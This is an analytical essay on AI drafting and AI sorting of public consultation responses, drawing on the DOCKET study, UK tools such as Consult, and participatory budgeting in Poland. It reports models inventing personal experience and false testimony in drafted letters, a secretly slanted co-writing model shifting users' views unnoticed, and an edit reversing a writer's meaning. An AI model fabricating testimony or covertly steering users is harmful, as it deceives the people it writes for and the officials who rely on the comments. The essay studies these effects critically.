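The town has 40 opponents for every 60 supporters, or odds of 0.67 to 1. The odds among comments are that figure multiplied by how much likelier an opponent is to write than a supporter. When writing a comment takes an hour, 2% of opponents and 0.2% of supporters write, so opponents are ten times as likely to do so. The odds become 6.7 to 1, meaning 87% of comments come from opponents. When it takes a minute, 6% of opponents and 5% of supporters write, so opponents are only 1.2 times as likely to do so and the odds fall to 0.8 to 1. If only opponents have the tool, they are 30 times as likely to write as supporters.

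A defender of effort would say that the council can learn from the 87% in the first row, even though it is a terrible estimate of what the town thinks and shouldn't be used as one. The council can infer that opponents were far more willing to give up an hour to write, so they may have more to lose. Once writing takes a minute, that difference in conviction almost disappears from the count, and the council has nearly six times as many letters to read.

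But people differ in how much of a burden writing is for them, as well as in how much they care. Someone writes when she cares enough to take on that burden. A retired solicitor can write a good letter before lunch and may rather enjoy it. Ana would have to write hers after a shift, and she'd find the official language harder. If the solicitor writes and Ana doesn't, the council can't conclude that he cares more.

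Free time and education probably don't explain the whole tenfold gap in the first row. Suppose that people with time to spare and practice at writing are ten times as likely to comment as everyone else. Those advantages would produce the entire gap only if every opponent had them and no supporter did. If half of the opponents and a fifth of the supporters had them, opponents would be about twice as likely to write, and conviction or something else would have to account for the remaining factor of five. So effort does carry some information about how strongly people feel, but the council sees only the totals and can't separate conviction from free time and education without asking people.

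The effort behind a comment is better evidence of conviction than of sincerity. A lobbyist may spend a week on a submission she doesn't believe, while a resident who takes a minute to say she opposes the plan may be completely sincere. High effort does discourage fakes, because a fraudster has to repeat the work for each one, though it didn't stop the marketing firms in 2017.

The 44% in the second row is close to the true 40% only because the two sides write at similar rates in this example, so it doesn't show that AI makes consultations representative. If 12% of opponents and 3% of supporters had written with AI's help, 73% of the comments would have been opposed. Participation also might not rise as much as it does in this imaginary town, where it increases nearly sixfold. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz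 and colleagues cite.

The case in the third row is the most worrying, and it is plausible. A campaign can build a drafting tool and offer it only to people who agree with it, as Dutch lung specialists accused Philip Morris of doing in the EU tobacco consultation. A ban on AI drafting could have the same effect if the council couldn't enforce it and one side was more inclined to obey. The council would do better to offer every resident the same help with drafting, which would at least bring the town closer to the case in the second row. If it still wanted to know who felt strongly, it could telephone a random sample of the people who wrote and ask what they would lose under the plan.

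## What language models put into a comment, and what they leave out

If a council gave every resident the same drafting tool, the comments drafted with it would share one model's habits. The model might add arguments that a resident had never considered, or leave out something only she knew. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared what models wrote about US federal rules with what people had submitted about the same rules.

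### What people's comments contain

The researchers collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones. Most of the findings rest on about 8.3 million of the comments, because many had no readable text and more than 70% went to the FCC. The researchers have not yet run their main analysis on the FCC comments.

Spangher and colleagues used language models to break rules and comments into small pieces so they could compare them. They split each rule into provisions, which are single requirements, permissions or prohibitions, such as "the bridge must stay closed to boats from 7 until 9". They split each comment into claims, each making one point about a provision. One comment from the American Civil Liberties Union on a Homeland Security proposal yielded five claims. Before this, the researchers grouped near-identical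 comments, so a form letter counted once however many people had sent it.

Software then found the claims that most resembled each provision, a small trained model discarded unlikely pairs, and GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, judged the rest. A similar process linked the agencies' published responses to the comments they addressed. At first, GPT-5 mini tended to treat a comment and a response on opposite sides as unrelated, and it agreed with a hand-checked set of matches only 67% of the time. Agreement rose to 96% once the prompt stated that a response can address opponents as well as supporters.

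The researchers could link about 18% of all comments to an agency response. Agencies agreed with 25% of those comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the others got an acknowledgement or an unclear answer.

Agencies also sometimes adopted commenters' wording. The researchers sampled 1,000 pairs of a commenter's claim and a related provision that the agency had modified or added after the proposal. The final rule adopted the commenter's wording in 10.8% of the pairs with a modified provision and 26% of those with a new one. The agency addressed the concern in its own words in a further 11.8% and 32%, respectively.

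An ordinary commenter's chance of seeing her words in a rule is almost certainly much lower than these rates, because the sample left out provisions that hadn't changed. Where the researchers could compare the proposed and final versions of a rule, 49% of the proposed provisions were unchanged, 43% had disappeared, and only 8% had been modified. Shared wording also doesn't prove that a comment influenced the rule. One commenter noted that a proposed block of restricted airspace would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule set a limit of 36 days. The aviation agency may have taken the limit from the comment, but the commenter must have had a source for the number, perhaps the plans behind the proposal.

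Economic arguments made up 63% of industry's claims, legal arguments 67% of law firms' claims, and safety arguments 39% of unions' claims. Individuals' claims were spread more widely, with 35% about the environment, 20% about health and 12% about fairness. The groups differed partly because they commented on different rules, but smaller differences remained when they commented on the same rule.

Spangher and colleagues also report that about 30% of comments show specialist knowledge, compared with nearly 10% of individuals' comments. The 30% can't be a share of all comments counted equally, because individuals sent more than 90% of them. Even if all the remaining comments showed specialist knowledge, the overall share would be only about 17%. Still, the figure of nearly 10% means that many individuals have something technical to contribute.

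### How closely the models matched them

For the test, the researchers chose 558 dockets whose proposals had between 5 and 100 provisions and had attracted at least three relevant claims. They gave five models the provisions and asked what comments the public was likely to submit. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two versions of Meta's Llama. In a separate exercise, the models wrote full letters.

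The researchers measured *precision*, the share of the model's claims that some person also made, and *recall*, the share of people's claims that the model also made. Suppose people make four points about the drawbridge rule: nurses cross before 7, charter boats will miss the tide, ambulances need a clear road, and the closed hours should not apply in August. A model produces ten points, and only the ones about boats and ambulances match. Its precision is 2 out of 10, or 20%, and its recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The model could raise its recall by writing more, but it might still leave out the nurses.

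With the basic prompt, the models' precision ranged from 18% to 30% and their recall from 27% to 40%. Asking them to write as seven different kinds of commenter, such as a union or a law firm, raised recall to as much as 60%, mainly because most models then wrote three to six times as many claims. GPT-5 had the lowest precision and the older Llama-3.3-70B had the highest, so a more capable model did not necessarily match the public's comments more closely.

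The models were much better at sounding like commenters than at making the same claims. Between 72% and 82% of their types of argument matched ones people had used, as did 65% to 80% of their stylistic habits, such as citing market trends. Part of this gap arises because the researchers compared each claim with at most three similar human claims, but compared each stylistic habit with every group of habits found on the docket. A general habit such as citing data is also easier to match than a specific request, such as starting at 6:30.

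Low precision isn't a fault in itself, because a person who notices a problem that everybody else missed also makes a claim that matches no one else's. The study gives no precision figure for human commenters. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims were different points about topics that people had raised, and some of those points may have been useful.

The kinds of claim that the models made are more revealing. Spangher and colleagues give this breakdown for GPT-5 mini:

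| Kind of claim | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a change to the provision | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the provision | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports the provision | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argues from procedure, such as unclear wording | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argues from values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argues from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A boat owner might write that the rule is unfair and the agency should drop it, while GPT-5 mini would tend to suggest a clearer definition of "weekday". The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for concrete points about specific provisions. But the human claims in the comparison also concerned specific provisions, and six times as many of them expressed opposition.

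The models also spread their comments more evenly across provisions than people did. People commented on 46% of the provisions in a docket, while the models commented on 78% to 99%. GPT-5 mini typically made about 46 claims, whether people had made 3 claims in the docket or 12,857. Human comments can show an agency which parts of a rule are causing trouble, but that information is lost when a model comments on everything.

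Personal experience almost disappeared from the lists of claims, but the models invented it in the full letters. The prompt encouraged this, because it called for a letter like one from a real member of the public, drawing on experience where relevant. On a docket about renewable fuel, GPT-5 wrote as "a Midwestern small-business owner" with a delivery fleet. GPT-5 mini wrote as a soybean farmer, and in another letter described friends and cousins who took second jobs or left town after a biodiesel plant cut shifts. The list of provisions seems to have included an unrelated rule on credit union advertising by mistake, so GPT-5 also made its business owner a long-time credit union member.

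Ana would notice if a draft called her a soybean farmer, but she might miss an invented claim that she had been late for work "several times" because of the bridge. If she sent the comment with that claim in it, the consultation would receive false testimony from a real nurse.

### Whose side the models took

Spangher and colleagues also measured how often a model and a person took the same side when both had made a point about the same thing. Most of the models agreed most often with government commenters, such as state agencies, and least often with unions. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with unions 48%. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B were 47% and 26%. GPT-5 agreed most often with industry (68%) and least often with unions (61%), but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

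People agreed with other commenters on the same docket 75% of the time, more than any model did. But people also agreed with unions less often than with other groups. When the researchers took human claims from other dockets of the same agency, those claims agreed with unions' claims only 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. The main text of the study says that models side with unions even less than other commenters do, while an appendix concludes that, against these baselines, models "are not more opposed to labor than other commenters are". The appendix is more convincing, but the best test would compare people with unions on the same docket, and the researchers had only six such pairs.

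If the appendix is right, the models' drafts lean toward the typical commenter's position rather than against unions in particular. That is still a flaw in a drafting tool, because an agency learns most from people whose position is unusual. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

The measurements are uncertain because language models did most of the judging. People who checked 52 of the pairs agreed with the judge, GPT-4o mini, on about 87%. But when four other models re-examined a sample, they confirmed only 18% to 33% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts that two claims were opposed. Two other models that re-judged all the pairs still found the lowest agreement with unions. AI may have written some of the comments treated as human, since the collection runs to 2026 and the researchers didn't screen it for AI text. They tested no model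 newer than GPT-5, which they ran with little reasoning.

The test's main limit is that nobody told the models anything about a particular citizen, so it is closest to the case where Ana types one line and sends whatever comes back. Asking a model to write as a union didn't make it noticeably better at reproducing what unions had said. Giving GPT-5 three relevant facts from other people's comments raised its precision from 18% to 25%, more than assigning it any role did. The models may therefore have lacked information more than instructions, and Ana could supply some of that information.

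### When a person supplies the content

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how much a writer's own input helps (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*). They asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals. Each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote a new paragraph from only the rating, the bullet points or the person's paragraph, and the person could edit the result. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

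With AI, the writers came across as more confident, by 7.8 points out of 100, and more extreme, by 4.5. They also seemed less angry and much better informed. Averaged over 20 such scales, the ratings moved by 10.5 points when the model had only the number, 10.2 when it had the bullet points, and 5 to 6 when it had the whole paragraph. So notes barely reduced the change, while the person's own prose roughly halved it. (The ratings measure the impression a writer makes, not whether her facts survive. A bullet point saying "nurses cross at 6:40" would probably reach the final text.)

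People edited only 23% of the drafts, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. This could mean that they approved the drafts too readily, or that they had struggled to say what they meant in their own text. Röttger and colleagues call the changes distortions, but they measured them against the person's own paragraph, which may also misrepresent her. Writers who had seemed unsure in their own text gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed sure gained fewer than 3. Some of the writers who seemed unsure may have been confident people who write hesitantly.

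The increase in extremeness is harder to defend. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics look more extreme, but they approved drafts that did. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling the model to preserve their stance made a reliable difference. An official can therefore take Ana's approval as good evidence that she supports the rule, but not that she feels as strongly as the letter suggests.

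In a smaller experiment, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Essays by heavy users were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without AI. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

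The two findings may be compatible. Röttger's models were always given the writer's position and argued for it, perhaps too firmly. Some of the heavy users may have asked for an essay without giving a position, and the model may have hedged. Such hedging would also fit GPT-5 mini's tendency to avoid opposing federal rules.

In the smaller experiment, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without AI, and recognised their own voice in them. Heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were just as satisfied.

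Even light editing can change a text's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had written that the technology was perhaps not ready because its "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to correct the grammar, a model deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". When told to make minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, including many of the first-person ones.

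That reversal may be unusual. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts in which AI made the style more uniform but did not change the core content. Abdulhai's main measure of meaning, the distance between numerical representations of two texts, probably also picks up changes in style. The models were also small. But a consultation response may contain only one important sentence, so Ana should check that sentence herself.

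Similarity between letters matters even if every letter is accurate. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which concerns personal narratives, cites earlier research in which AI gave individual writers a wider range of ideas but made their work less varied as a group. Röttger's readers likewise saw less difference between writers who had used AI. An official who reads two hundred letters in the same friendly, well-informed tone will struggle to tell which writer is about to lose her business.

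### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

An assistant can influence what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to favour one side.

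People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticized social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed. The effect on the posts persisted among people who spent four to six minutes writing, so haste doesn't fully explain it.

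The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, chose a topic on which few people have fixed views, and surveyed participants soon after they had written. The result shows what a biased assistant can do, but does not measure the effect of an ordinary one. It is most relevant to drafting tools from organisations with a stake in the outcome, such as Philip Morris's tool for the EU tobacco consultation (the company denies that it steered anyone).

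It also exposes a weakness in the idea of sincere input. Suppose Ana is undecided about the bridge, and a motorists' club's assistant keeps suggesting reasons to close it to boats. She comes to support the rule, so the letter she approves is sincere. A leaflet from the club could have persuaded her too, but she would have known whose arguments she was reading. An agency can't detect the assistant's influence from the letter, though it could ask campaigns to disclose who built the tool and what instructions they gave it.

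*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one way such influence might work. When suggestions appear at the cursor, writers spend less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and extending the model's. This harms a consultation even when the model is neutral, because the information the agency lacks is often in the writer's memory. If a paragraph about congestion appears before Ana has thought about her mornings, she may improve the paragraph and never mention the shift change.

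### Help that starts from the person's concern

A better tool would ask the person questions before writing anything, as Caputo's proposed agency-run interface would. His interface would also link each explanation to the document it is based on, so Ana could see where the traffic figures came from. People could still write freely if they preferred.

The agency would have a conflict of interest, because it would be helping people to criticise its own proposal. Caputo acknowledges that it could play down costs or present the alternatives unfairly without lying. He suggests a legal duty to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, outside checks on samples of the tool's answers, and a right to sue over biased ones. Jakesch's results make these safeguards look necessary, because most users can't be relied on to spot a slant.

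His design may also push people towards the procedural language that GPT-5 mini already overuses, because it frames comments in terms that the agency must address. The interface could also tell people when they had no relevant objection. That would save everyone time if a boat owner had misread the hours, but a tool that looked only for legally significant points might also dismiss his view that the river should stay open to boats, which Mendelson would want the agency to hear.

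Nobody has tested Caputo's interface. Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) partly tested the idea with *AI-Voyager*, a system that lets people search thousands of laws, bills and policies, ask questions about them and draft changes. Its answers link to the exact passage. In their study, 24 people, six of them in pilots, explored two bills on AI that they barely knew. When asked what they would change, they mostly wanted to know how the provisions would apply, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it.

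Those are similar to the procedural points that GPT-5 mini made, so people make such points too. People who read a bill for the first time and have no particular stake in it may naturally start with them. An affected person has more to add, so a tool should find out early whether its user is affected.

Participants found the citations reassuring but rarely opened the sources. A link to the traffic study would therefore not protect Ana much if the tool had misread it. The researchers did not test the drafting feature, so the study can't show whether a finished text would have kept people's concerns.

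### What drafting help adds and removes

A consultation works well as deliberation when it brings out relevant facts and reasons, including unwelcome ones, and the authority can weigh them against each other. AI drafting helps with some of this. People who would otherwise have sent one angry line can give clearer reasons, and weak writers seem to benefit most. A model will also read the dull provisions. People ignored more than half of the provisions in the average docket that Spangher and colleagues tested, and some of those probably contained mistakes that a patient reader would catch.

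But the experiments suggest that a model left to itself weakens the parts of a comment that officials can't get from their own staff or software. It turns flat opposition into a request for clarification and replaces values and experience with procedure. An agency could get a list of unclear definitions from a model without consulting anyone, but it can't learn from one which residents think the rule is unjust, or when the nurses cross. Even if it gives no weight to the number of comments, it loses that information if a thousand people's objections all arrive as drafting suggestions.

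How much is lost probably depends on the order in which things happen. Ana could first say in her own words what happens on the bridge and what she wants. The tool could then explain the proposal, put the boat owners' case to her, and ask whether she had changed her mind. Only after that would it draft, and it would leave her account unedited at the top of the letter, with its own arguments below. She would still have to check the draft, but an official could compare it with what she had said. (An AI proxy that votes for her would leave her no draft to correct.)

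None of these studies tested this in a live consultation, though it would be easy to do. An authority could randomly assign respondents to a blank form, a tool that drafts at once, or a tool that asks questions first. It could then count how many checkable facts each group contributed that the authority didn't already have. A week later, it could show people their responses and ask which sentences they would take out.

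## How officials use software to sort and summarise responses

When thousands of responses arrive, officials group the ones that repeat each other and sort the rest by subject. Software can do both, but the usual method of grouping fails when AI drafts the responses, and the sorting can become misleading.

### Grouping letters by their wording

ACUS recommends de-duplication for mass comments. The software compares short runs of words. Suppose the motorists' club gives its members this letter about the drawbridge:

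> Please keep the bridge closed to boats from seven until nine so that people can get to work on time.

The software splits the letter into overlapping three-word sequences, such as "please keep the" and "keep the bridge". The letter's 20 words give 18 sequences. One member changes "people" to "nurses", which alters three of them. The two letters then share 15 of the 21 different sequences they contain between them, an overlap of 71%. If the agency groups letters that overlap by more than 50%, it will treat these two as copies.

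Another member asks a model to reword the club's letter:

> Commuters would reach their jobs punctually if no vessels could pass the drawbridge between 7 and 9 a.m.

This rewording makes the same request for the same reason, but it shares no three-word sequence with the original, so the overlap is zero. A lower threshold wouldn't catch it, and would start to group unrelated letters that all begin "I am writing to". If a thousand members each send a different rewording, the agency sees what look like a thousand independent letters instead of a thousand copies of one letter.

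Comparing every pair of letters would also take too long, since a million letters make about 500 billion pairs. Spangher and colleagues grouped their comments with a shortcut called MinHash. The software puts all the sequences in a random order and keeps the first one that appears in each letter. The chance that two letters keep the same sequence equals their overlap, so the share of matches across many random orders is a good estimate of that overlap. Because MinHash still measures only shared wording, it misses the same paraphrases.

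### Grouping letters by their claims

An agency could instead have a language model list the claims in each letter and group the claims, as Spangher and colleagues did after removing near-identical copies. The club's letter, the edited copy and the paraphrase would all fall under "keep the bridge closed from 7 to 9 so that people can get to work".

Agencies already answer comments in groups, replying to what "many commenters" argued. The FCC's net neutrality decision was unusual in citing individual comments by number, which gave Spangher and colleagues a set of known links between comments and replies. Their method found 88% of those links and about nine times as many others, partly because one reply often covers many comments that the agency doesn't name.

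This method helps Ana if the software separates her claims. It then groups her support for the rule with everyone else's and lists her request for a 6:30 start on its own, where an official is more likely to notice it. If the software gives each letter only one label, her request is lost under "supports the rule".

When software groups similar responses, someone who makes only a common point no longer gets a separate entry. An agency that wants to know how many people hold a view must therefore record how many made each point, and be careful about what it infers from the count. The count is the same whether five hundred people each noticed a problem on their way to work or five hundred people responded to a club's email, but the first group is better evidence that the problem is widespread. Officials could once tell such groups apart by differences in wording, but now they would do better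 to ask respondents whether an organisation suggested that they write.

### How Consult works

The best-documented government tool for sorting responses is Consult, built by the Incubator for AI, a team in Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The tool's official transparency record, DSIT's *Consult*, described these steps in May 2025, when the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

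1. The model adds background to each consultation question, so that the later steps have some context.
2. It labels each free-text answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It lists the themes in successive batches of answers.
4. It merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, one theme might be "freedom of choice".
5. It assigns each answer to any themes that fit and gives a reason.

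Officials can edit the themes before the last step and correct the assignments after it. A dashboard then shows how often each theme came up. Ana might appear there as someone who agrees with the rule and mentions "hours of closure". An official would have to open her comment to learn that she wants the hours to start earlier.

The government's main example is the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales in 2025. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

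The Independent Water Commission (2025) describes a more complicated process. Of its 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through four campaigns. Two campaigns ran surveys based on the Commission's questions, and the Commission merged those answers with its own where the questions matched. It considered the other campaigns' responses separately, including 970 that followed a single template from the charity WildFish. Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent in their own format, but residents who filled in the form may not have had an expert read their answers.

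The Incubator for AI is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

### How well Consult matches human reviewers

In an early test, completed in November 2024, two policy advisers sorted 200 responses to each of three questions by theme, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two advisers. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, which means many responses have no obviously correct label.

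Later evaluations used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If a reviewer finds two themes in Ana's comment, travel to work and the starting time, and Consult finds only travel to work, Consult's precision is 100%, its recall is 50% and its F1 score is 0.67. It would get the same score for finding only the starting time, even though that theme is more useful to the agency.

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, reported the first trial on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered a much larger consultation on health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. In the main phase they left 73% unchanged. These are the average F1 scores from the two trials and the water review:

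| Consultation | Consult compared with reviewers | Reviewers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Incubator for AI concluded from the benefits results that Consult was at least "as good as a human process". The comparison can't support that, because Consult showed the reviewers its themes for the answers and they changed only the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two editors each change 10 sentences in the same 100-sentence draft, with no overlap. Each still agrees with the draft on 90 sentences, but they agree with each other on only 80. People who edit the same draft will often end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft isn't very good.

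The government's announcement about the water review makes another unfair comparison. It reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) provides better evidence from another British tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. The software's F1 score was 0.75 when people sorted responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when they corrected its answers. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring on the software's answers may not explain the whole gap, but the lower figure is the safer guide. Where the department could compare how different people sorted the same responses,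 the software generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. These tools therefore probably handle common themes roughly as well as a human analyst.

These tools may be less dependable on campaign responses. In the benefits consultation, Consult's F1 scores against two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42 on answers from one campaign, though the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other. On a second batch, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluation doesn't explain the higher score, which may have been due more to the reviewers or the list of themes than to the software.

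### Whether unusual views survive

Software can score well on average and still miss every point that only a few people made. In the Scottish trial, Makinson and colleagues let Consult and the reviewers use the label "Other" for a reason missing from the list of themes. Reviewers used it 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they had found a reason in the response.

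Some of the "Other" labels were mistakes or stood for general negativity. When the reviewers looked again, they also found most of the missing themes in Consult's original long list. So the software had often identified the unusual points, but they were lost when the list was shortened.

In the benefits trial, reviewers marked 4.5% of the answers in the main phase, about 3,200, as "None of the above". The Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. That seems right, but the unusual points may well be among those 3,200 answers. The Incubator's test of whether Consult ranked themes correctly also left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. The team checked for bias by disability and found almost none, with "None of the above" applied to 4.4% of answers from both disabled and non-disabled people. The list therefore covered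 both groups about equally well, but a disabled person's unusual objection could still be missing from the results.

Without human help, the transport tool found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had identified. About half of the themes it produced had no match on the human list. The Department for Transport did not establish whether those were inventions, minor points or real themes that people had missed.

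The tool also searches for rare but important points, which the department calls "golden insights". Officials review these and read a random sample of responses to check for omissions, but a sample is likely to miss rare points. If three nurses out of 6,000 respondents mention the shift change, an official who reads 200 responses has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the three. Conventional analysis has a similar weakness, because analysts often draw up their themes from 100 or 200 responses. Software that processes all 6,000 might find the nurses' point while the themes are being drawn up.

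Most of this evidence comes from teams that built the tools. The department cites independent research by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), who found that models' errors in sorting interviews varied with who was speaking. They found no consistent pattern across demographic groups or models, so a tool that shows no bias on one consultation may still show it on the next. The department found no such bias in its own tool.

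### When AI writes and AI reads

All of these evaluations compare the software's labels with the text, but the text of an AI-drafted comment may not reflect what the sender thinks. If Consult filed Ana's six generic paragraphs under "congestion", "fuel" and "regional economy", a reviewer would mark all three labels correct. If 2,000 other people sent similar letters, the dashboard could show the regional economy as a leading public concern even though no resident had thought of it.

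Real concerns can also get lost. If the model drafting a boat owner's letter turns his flat opposition to a rule into a request to define "weekday" more clearly, the sorting software puts the letter under "clarity of definitions". An official who sees only the totals won't learn that he objects to the rule.

Officials can still check the facts in AI-drafted letters, for instance by ringing the hospital to ask when shifts change. If people fill in the tick-box questions themselves, their answers also show their position without either model interpreting it. But officials can't tell from the theme counts how many people had a reason in mind before a model suggested it. A form could ask respondents to write one sentence, without AI, on what the proposal would change for them, and officials could analyse those sentences separately. Some people would ignore the instruction, but most would probably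 find one sentence easier to write than to delegate.

### Does a response count as read?

The case for these tools is strongest when officials would otherwise read only a sample of responses, face a long delay or hire an outside contractor, which the Incubator for AI says can cost up to £100,000 per consultation. Software processes every response. Human analysts also make mistakes. In Consult's early test, the two advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place.

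But software can process a response without any official considering it. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about whether departments can use AI and still appropriately read and consider all responses. The UK Supreme Court's test requires the authority to take responses into account conscientiously, and it is hard to see how it could do that if no official looked beyond the totals.

The list of themes matters more than any single label, because officials who rely on the dashboard can't see a point that has no theme. The Scottish reviewers split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, because they needed that detail for their decisions. The split was sensible, but it shows that the people running a consultation can shape what it appears to have found. The reviewers found the work exhausting and said each round was as hard as the last. The Department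 for Transport puts its staff time into reviewing themes and makes formal checks of individual labels optional. That is probably the right priority, as long as someone also reads the responses that fit no theme.

### A record that people can check

The transport tool gives officials an explanation of how it produced and merged each theme. People who respond to consultations need something similar but rarely get it. DSIT says Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Consult doesn't make policy decisions, but wrongly labelling Ana's comment "No Reason Given" could affect whether anyone considers her point.

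Outsiders can't check the themes against the responses unless the responses are public. When a member of Parliament asked about the water review, the minister replied that the Commission would decide whether to publish the submissions it received, as Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* (2025) records.

Publishing comments doesn't show that officials considered them. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations about AI in Australia, Colombia and the US. All three governments published comments, but they found little sign that officials had responded to them. Australia received 510 submissions, the US 326 and Colombia 73. One person could have read any of those sets in a few weeks, so a lack of sorting software doesn't explain why there was so little sign of a response.

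An agency could send each respondent a list of the claims it had taken from her comment, with the passage behind each one, and let her correct it. Its final report could then number and answer the claims so that she could look hers up. Parts of this already exist. The FCC cited individual comments in 2017. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, software that summarises group discussions and lets participants challenge the summary before they leave. Other systems have people vote on statements that AI drafts.

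Ana's list might include support for the rule, a request that it start at 6:30 and a worry about regional productivity. If she crossed out the last item, the agency would learn that the worry had come from the model.

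## Participatory budgeting: verified residents with limited votes

In participatory budgeting, a city decides beforehand who may vote and how many choices each person gets, and the winning projects receive public money. When officials count the themes in a consultation, they include comments from anyone who chose to write, and they often can't tell whether somebody wrote twice. A vote total therefore means more than a count of themes, but people also have more to gain by falsifying it.

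### From a resident's idea to a finished project

Most histories of participatory budgeting begin with Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city whose residents started deciding part of its budget in 1989. In early schemes, the city council chose the projects after discussing them with residents' representatives, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024). Recent schemes usually end in a public vote.

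*Leveraging LLMs for Privacy-Aware* (2025) divides participatory budgeting into three phases. Residents submit ideas, officials remove the ones that are impractical or repeat each other, and residents vote on the rest. The city then funds the winning ideas and either does the work itself or finds an organisation to do it.

MacRae (2025) writes in *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* that more than half of Europe's participatory budgeting schemes are in Poland. Sopot held the first city-level vote in 2011, and since 2019 the law has required every major city to run one. The cities must set aside at least 0.5% of their budgets for these schemes and generally spend less than 2%, compared with typically 2% to 10% in Brazil.

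### Who votes in Kraków and Elbląg

In 2024, Kraków spent 46 million zł (€10.8 million) on 163 projects chosen from about 1,100 proposals. In 2025 it offered 51 million zł and put 737 projects on the ballot, 141 city-wide and the rest in single districts. Each voter could give points to three city-wide projects and three district projects. According to khk.krakow.pl's *51 mln zł w rękach mieszkańców* (2025), anyone of any age living in the city could vote, online or on paper, even if they were officially registered elsewhere.

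One district council in Kraków asked the city to set a minimum voting age of 12. According to Urząd Miasta Krakowa's *Raport z konsultacji społecznych* (2025), the city refused because the law treats a citizens' budget as a special form of consultation that must be open to people of all ages. So Polish law uses the word "consultation" for something that works much more like an election.

Turnout is low compared with most elections. Radio Kraków, the regional public broadcaster, reported a record 69,500 voters in Kraków's tenth vote, in 2023, which was under 9% of the city's roughly 800,000 inhabitants. In Elbląg, a northern city of a little over 100,000, 10,752 people voted in October 2026, according to portEl.pl's *Znamy wyniki głosowania w XV edycji Budżetu Obywatelskiego*. Each could choose one of 29 city-wide projects and up to five in their own district. Children there need a parent's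 consent to vote.

These figures don't show who the voters were, but Kraków's results suggest that families involved in youth football were over-represented. A children's football project came first among city-wide projects in 2023 with nearly 9,000 votes, about one for every eight people who took part. A football club can remind hundreds of parents to vote in one message, while residents who want a bench outside the chemist's have no contact list to use.

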